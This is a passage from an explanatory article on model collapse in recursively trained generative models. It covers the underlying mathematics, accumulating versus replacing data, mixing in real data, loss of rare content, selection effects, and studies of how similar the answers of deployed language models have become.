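The simplest version of the loop has no language in it. Draw $M$ numbers from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, fit a new curve to them, draw $M$ numbers from the new curve, and repeat. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit the curve, chooses the one that makes the numbers most probable. Its mean is the sample average $\bar{x}$, and its variance is

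$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

This variance tends to be too small because the numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. Expanding the square gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}(x_i-\bar{x})^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{M}(x_i-\mu)^2 - M(\bar{x}-\mu)^2$$

On the right, the first term has an expected value of $M\sigma^2$. The average of $M$ numbers has variance $\sigma^2/M$, so the second term has an expected value of $\sigma^2$. Subtracting and dividing by $M$ gives the expected variance of the new curve, and repeating the process for $n$ rounds gives

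$$E[\hat{\sigma}_n^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^n\sigma^2$$

With 100 numbers per round, each round removes 1 percent of the remaining variance on average, leaving about 37 percent after 100 rounds. With 10,000 numbers per round, 99 percent is left after 100 rounds. This kind of narrowing would therefore be negligible for a subject with millions of documents, but not for one with a few dozen.

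As the curve narrows, its centre also drifts. Each new average differs from the previous one by a random amount, so separate runs end with narrow curves in different places. After 100 rounds with 100 numbers each, the expected squared distance from the true mean is about 63 percent of $\sigma^2$, equal to the variance the curve is expected to have lost.

Dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$ corrects the bias, so the expected variance no longer falls. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. To see how both can be true, suppose each round multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one rise and one fall leave only 75 percent of the original variance. Over many rounds, a few runs reach enormous variances and keep the average across runs constant, while nearly all the others shrink towards zero.

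### Keeping the old data

The calculation changes if the original data stay in the training set. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares what happens when each model's output replaces the earlier data and when it is added to them. It uses linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns from $T$ real examples. Its predictions, with random noise added, become the answers that the next model learns from.

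If each new batch replaces the old one, every round adds the same amount of error. Earlier researchers had shown that the error at generation $n$ is then

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If the batches accumulate, the batch from round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the training set when it arrives. Its noise has $1/i$ of its full effect on the model and $1/i^2$ of its full effect on the squared error, so the total is

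$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

This sum never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.645. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a case in between, in which each dataset is entirely synthetic but as large as the accumulated one would be. The terms are then $1/i$, and their sum grows slowly but without limit. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's error.

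| Generation | Replace the data | Replace with larger synthetic datasets | Accumulate the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The exact formulas assume that there are more examples than inputs, that the inputs are independent, and that every round reuses the same inputs with new answers. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the limit to a wider class of statistical models. Accumulation limits the damage, but even in the best case the later models are up to 64 percent worse than the first, which was trained on real data alone.

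Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Replacing the training stories with each model's own output made the next model worse at predicting original test stories. When the researchers added the output to all the earlier stories instead, later models did as well as the first or better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a good original dataset, not of human writing in particular.

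Their image experiment shows that a limit on average error doesn't guarantee variety. They repeatedly trained a model to generate faces and kept all the earlier pictures. The error rose much more slowly than when new pictures replaced the old ones. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories largely disappeared.

Accumulation also requires a training set that grows every round. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) added a third option, which keeps all the data but trains each model on a fixed-size sample. They tested all three options by fitting bell curves, estimating more flexible distributions and fine-tuning language models. Replacement led to collapse in every setting, while accumulation kept the models stable. With fixed-size samples, performance declined slowly.

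A likely reason for the decline is that each model is trained on fewer original examples. If every round adds a batch of the same size, only about a tenth of the tenth model's sample is original. With full accumulation, the share of original examples falls just as fast, but all of them stay in the training set.

### One outside example in every round

Fitting a model with a prior assumption or adding a little new data can also prevent collapse. In *Lost in Retraining* (2025, later published in *Physical Review Letters*), Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi proved this for many models in the exponential family, which includes the bell curve and the biased coin. A few averages are enough to fit any model in this family.

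With maximum likelihood and no outside data, the average that a model learns stays the same in expectation from one round to the next. For example, if a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and the share of heads in each round of tosses becomes the next coin's probability of heads, some round will eventually come up all heads or all tails. Every later coin then lands the same way. The process turns a mild bias into a complete one, with exactly a 60 percent chance of ending on heads.

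Adding a single example from outside the loop in every round can prevent this, even if the model generates millions of its own. The equations include the outside example in every round, but King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* and Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* describe the remedy as one data point, which could suggest adding it only once.

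Preventing collapse doesn't make the model accurate, either. If the outside examples are tosses of a fair coin, with $m$ of them per round, the equations imply that the probability of heads, $p$, eventually follows the distribution

$$f(p) \propto p^{\,m-1}(1-p)^{m-1}$$

With one outside toss per round, the model's coin never gets permanently stuck on heads or tails, but in the long run its probability of heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With ten outside tosses per round, that probability usually stays between about 0.3 and 0.7.

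A prior, an assumption that pulls the fitted values towards ones considered plausible in advance, is less reliable. One prevented collapse in the team's simulations of a model of magnets, but a common prior did not prevent it for a distribution of counts. In *Lost in Retraining*, a news article from the physics institute ICTP, Foffano notes that realistic neural networks differ from the models in the study.

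### How fast the share of real data can fall

In practice, new data from the web mix human and AI text, usually without labels. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies this case with a bell curve in any number of dimensions. Each round adds a batch of data, part real and part generated by the current model, and the next model is trained on all the accumulated data without distinguishing real from generated.

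They prove that the model approaches the true distribution exactly when

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the synthetic share of batch $t$, $n_t$ is its size, and $N_{t+1}$ is the size of the whole dataset after adding the batch. Each term is therefore the proportion of the dataset made up of new real examples from that round.

If all the batches are the same size, $n_t/N_{t+1}$ is roughly $1/t$. A constant real share of 1 percent then gives 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the model keeps improving. It keeps improving even if the real share falls towards zero, as long as the share falls slowly enough. If the share shrinks like $1/\ln t$, it is still about 7 percent at round one million, and the error continues towards zero. If the share shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, reaching 0.1 percent at that round, the sum is finite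 and the error never disappears.

The proportion of real data determines how fast the model improves. While less than half of each new batch is synthetic, the error falls at the same rate as with entirely real data. Above half, progress slows sharply:

| Synthetic share of each batch | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Less than 50% | 2 times as much |
| 75% | 4 times as much |
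| 90% | 32 times as much |
| 99% | About 10¹⁵ times as much |

By this standard, a crawl with AI text on about a quarter of its pages is safe. But the calculation assumes that all synthetic data are samples from the current model, whereas much of the content of a rephrased web page still comes from the original writer.

Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on mixtures of real and generated pictures. It did better with more real pictures, as the theory predicts. But when the share of generated pictures was high, it eventually stopped improving, which the theory doesn't predict. They suggest that a better training method or a larger model might fix this.

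*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a study of regression, finds that mixing in real data generally does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share falls to zero. It defines synthetic data as any data from a distribution that differs from the real one. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, by contrast, the generator improves as it gets more real data, so its output becomes more realistic. The two results can therefore both hold, although they seem to conflict, and which one applies depends on whether the flaws in synthetic data shrink over time.

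Whether accumulation prevents collapse also depends on the statistical model. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that it can under standard assumptions, even without new real data, if the samples are large enough. They also construct artificial cases outside those assumptions in which a method that works well on real data collapses arbitrarily quickly on accumulated synthetic data.

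### Training on text of unknown origin

Treating all the data alike is not always best. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that can't tell which examples are real but know when each batch arrived. The simplest task is to estimate an average. If every batch after the first is synthetic, averaging all the data eventually gives an estimate with 1.645 times the variance of one based on the first batch alone, so including the later batches makes the estimate worse.

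When the later batches include some real data, discarding them wastes information. The researchers instead give each later batch a weight equal to its real share, so a batch that is 90 percent synthetic counts a tenth as much as the first. They prove this is better than equal weighting when the synthetic share is high enough. A developer could do something similar, without identifying AI text page by page, by giving more weight to web pages crawled before chatbots became common.

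The problem can be worse when models learn to sort examples into two categories. Suppose 60 percent of the new labels come from the previous model and the rest are correct. If that model mislabels a certain kind of example, most of the new labels for that kind are wrong too, and a model trained to match as many labels as possible will repeat the mistake. Amin and colleagues prove that models trained with this standard method can stop improving once more than half of the new labels come from the previous model.

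They also construct methods that keep improving at any level of contamination, partly by using a record of earlier models' predictions. These methods are designed without regard to how much computation they need, so they show that the problem is solvable in principle but don't give developers a practical procedure.

### Rare content that disappears unnoticed

A category can remain common in a model's output while its most typical members become rarer. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained an image generator on small pictures of clothing, mixing new real pictures with the previous model's output. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share.

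This can happen when changes to the generated data push other items across the category's boundary while scattering its typical members. Similarly, a developer who counts documents by topic might not notice that a topic's typical documents are disappearing.

To predict such losses without running every possible sequence of models, the researchers trained many models for one round each on different mixtures of data and recorded how much rare content each reproduced. They combined these results with the exact probabilities of drawing different numbers of rare examples to calculate the risk that a sequence would fail after six rounds. They counted a sequence as failed if its final model generated typical rare examples at less than half their original rate.

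For nine of the ten simple generators tested, the predicted risk was off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, the average error was 16.4 points, because the model's behaviour kept changing from round to round. The method assumes that developers know how much new real data each round contains, and that each model learns only from that data and the previous model's output. The main experiments used training sets of 128 examples, so the method may not work as well for language models.

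### Selection by a test and selection by taste

The calculations so far assume that a model's output enters training as a random sample. In practice, developers often choose which outputs to keep, and the result depends on what they select for.

A test that rejects wrong answers can improve accuracy without favouring a style. Suppose half of a model's answers to a problem are wrong, and the correct ones use three methods, which make up 30, 15 and 5 percent of all answers. After the test removes the wrong answers, the three methods make up 60, 30 and 10 percent of those left. Repeating the test changes nothing, because all the remaining answers pass. The rarest method could still disappear by chance in a small sample, or because the test rejects unusual but correct answers.

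*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes having models check their own output. In the paper's analysis, errors grow exponentially over repeated training without enough real data, and self-verification can prevent collapse when real data are scarce. This depends on whether the model can detect its own mistakes. If it mainly accepts text that looks familiar, the check selects for style as well as correctness.

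A preference for a style, unlike a correctness test, keeps changing the mixture every time it is applied, as in the goblin calculation. New human writing can limit the effect. Let $p$ be the style's share of the outputs, $w$ its advantage in selection, and $h$ the share of the training text that is new human writing, in which the style has its original frequency, $p_0$. If the next model reproduces its training mixture, the style's new share is

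$$p' = (1-h)\,\frac{wp}{1+(w-1)p} + h\,p_0$$

For example, suppose the style starts at 25 percent and has an advantage of 1.2. Without human writing, its share reaches 67 percent after ten rounds and continues towards 100 percent. It levels off at about 63 percent if a tenth of the text is human, and at about 29 percent if half is. A constant supply of human writing therefore keeps the style from taking over completely, but the supply must be large to keep the effect small.

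The fifth link could therefore fail with enough human writing, even if all the others held. But the calculation assumes that human writing doesn't change. If people adopt the chatbots' style, $p_0$ and the final level both rise.

People also select which AI text reaches the web. *Technohybridism* (2026), an essay on language in societies that use AI, points out that the machine-written text people and institutions choose to keep can become training data. People may remove mistakes, but they may also favour a polished chatbot style.

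Even the settings used to generate text can act as a preference. Xie and Hu (2026) explain in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that a low temperature setting, which makes probable words even more probable, removes rare content. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares each probability and rescales the results, so probabilities of 90 and 10 percent become about 98.8 and 1.2 percent. Using the same setting in the next round would reduce the less common word to about 0.015 percent. Unlike the sampling losses in the bell-curve example, this happens however much text the model generates. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also found that replacement caused faster deterioration at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.

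### Models that learn from one another

A model trained on web text learns from the output of many other models as well as its own. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, tested the effect of this by fine-tuning two copies of a small Llama model for 15 rounds. Both copies trained on a shared collection of books. One also trained on science questions and the other on maths problems. In the main version of the experiment, half of each round's data was the two models' latest output, pooled so that each model trained on text from both.

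The exchange helped each model with the other's subject. The science model's average surprise on maths text fell from 2.0 to 1.4, but rose to 2.5 when both models trained only on their original data. The maths model's average surprise on science text fell from 3.7 to 3.0 with the exchange, but rose to 4.2 without it. Neither model became much worse at its own subject.

The two models' answers also became more alike. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which compares the meanings of two texts on a scale where 1 is the maximum. For science questions, the similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 with the exchange and fell to 0.70 without it. For maths, it rose from 0.88 to 0.93 with the exchange and fell to 0.79 without it.

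Some of this convergence comes from learning the same subject, since two models that both know how to solve a problem should give similar answers. The passages from books are a better test of whether the models became more alike in general. Similarity on those passages rose from 0.50 to 0.64 with the exchange and to 0.59 without it, so most of the increase came from training on the same books rather than from sharing model-written text.

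### Similar answers from deployed models

According to Live Science, no AI system in use has suffered model collapse. Turgeman and Tirer note that generative models are still improving dramatically. Neither point rules out a loss of variety, because a model can get better at most tasks while giving a narrower range of answers.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) report the most widely discussed evidence of such narrowing in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations with chatbots. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen gave exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

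The researchers also asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. The answers formed two main groups on a two-dimensional map, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. The researchers don't know why different models give such similar answers, but suggest shared data sources or contamination with synthetic data as possible causes.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that Jiang and colleagues exaggerated the effect by comparing answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to be less similar. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers that addressed the same request with clearly different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of those pairs also had similarity scores above 0.8, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that two answers express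 the same idea.

Some of the effect remained in this comparison. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. But neither team collected human answers to the same requests. People asked for a metaphor about time might also mention rivers often, so the studies can't show how much less varied models are than people.

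Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. Although 80.5 percent involved a river, rarer answers remained, comparing time to a pickpocket, a glacier or a calligrapher. Changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. In model collapse, by contrast, a model loses rare content and can't produce it whatever the prompt. Strongly favouring the most common answer is a different problem, and post-training could cause it even if no model is trained on an earlier model's output.

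Testing for a loop would require comparing successive models. Jiang and colleagues had collected answers from 43 older models, and 90.2 percent of the metaphors for time in those answers involved a river, so the newer models were less repetitive on this request. The comparison is rough because the request was worded slightly differently, and because the older models were all open while the newer ones came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A better test would give the same requests to several generations of one developer's models and compare their answers with people's.
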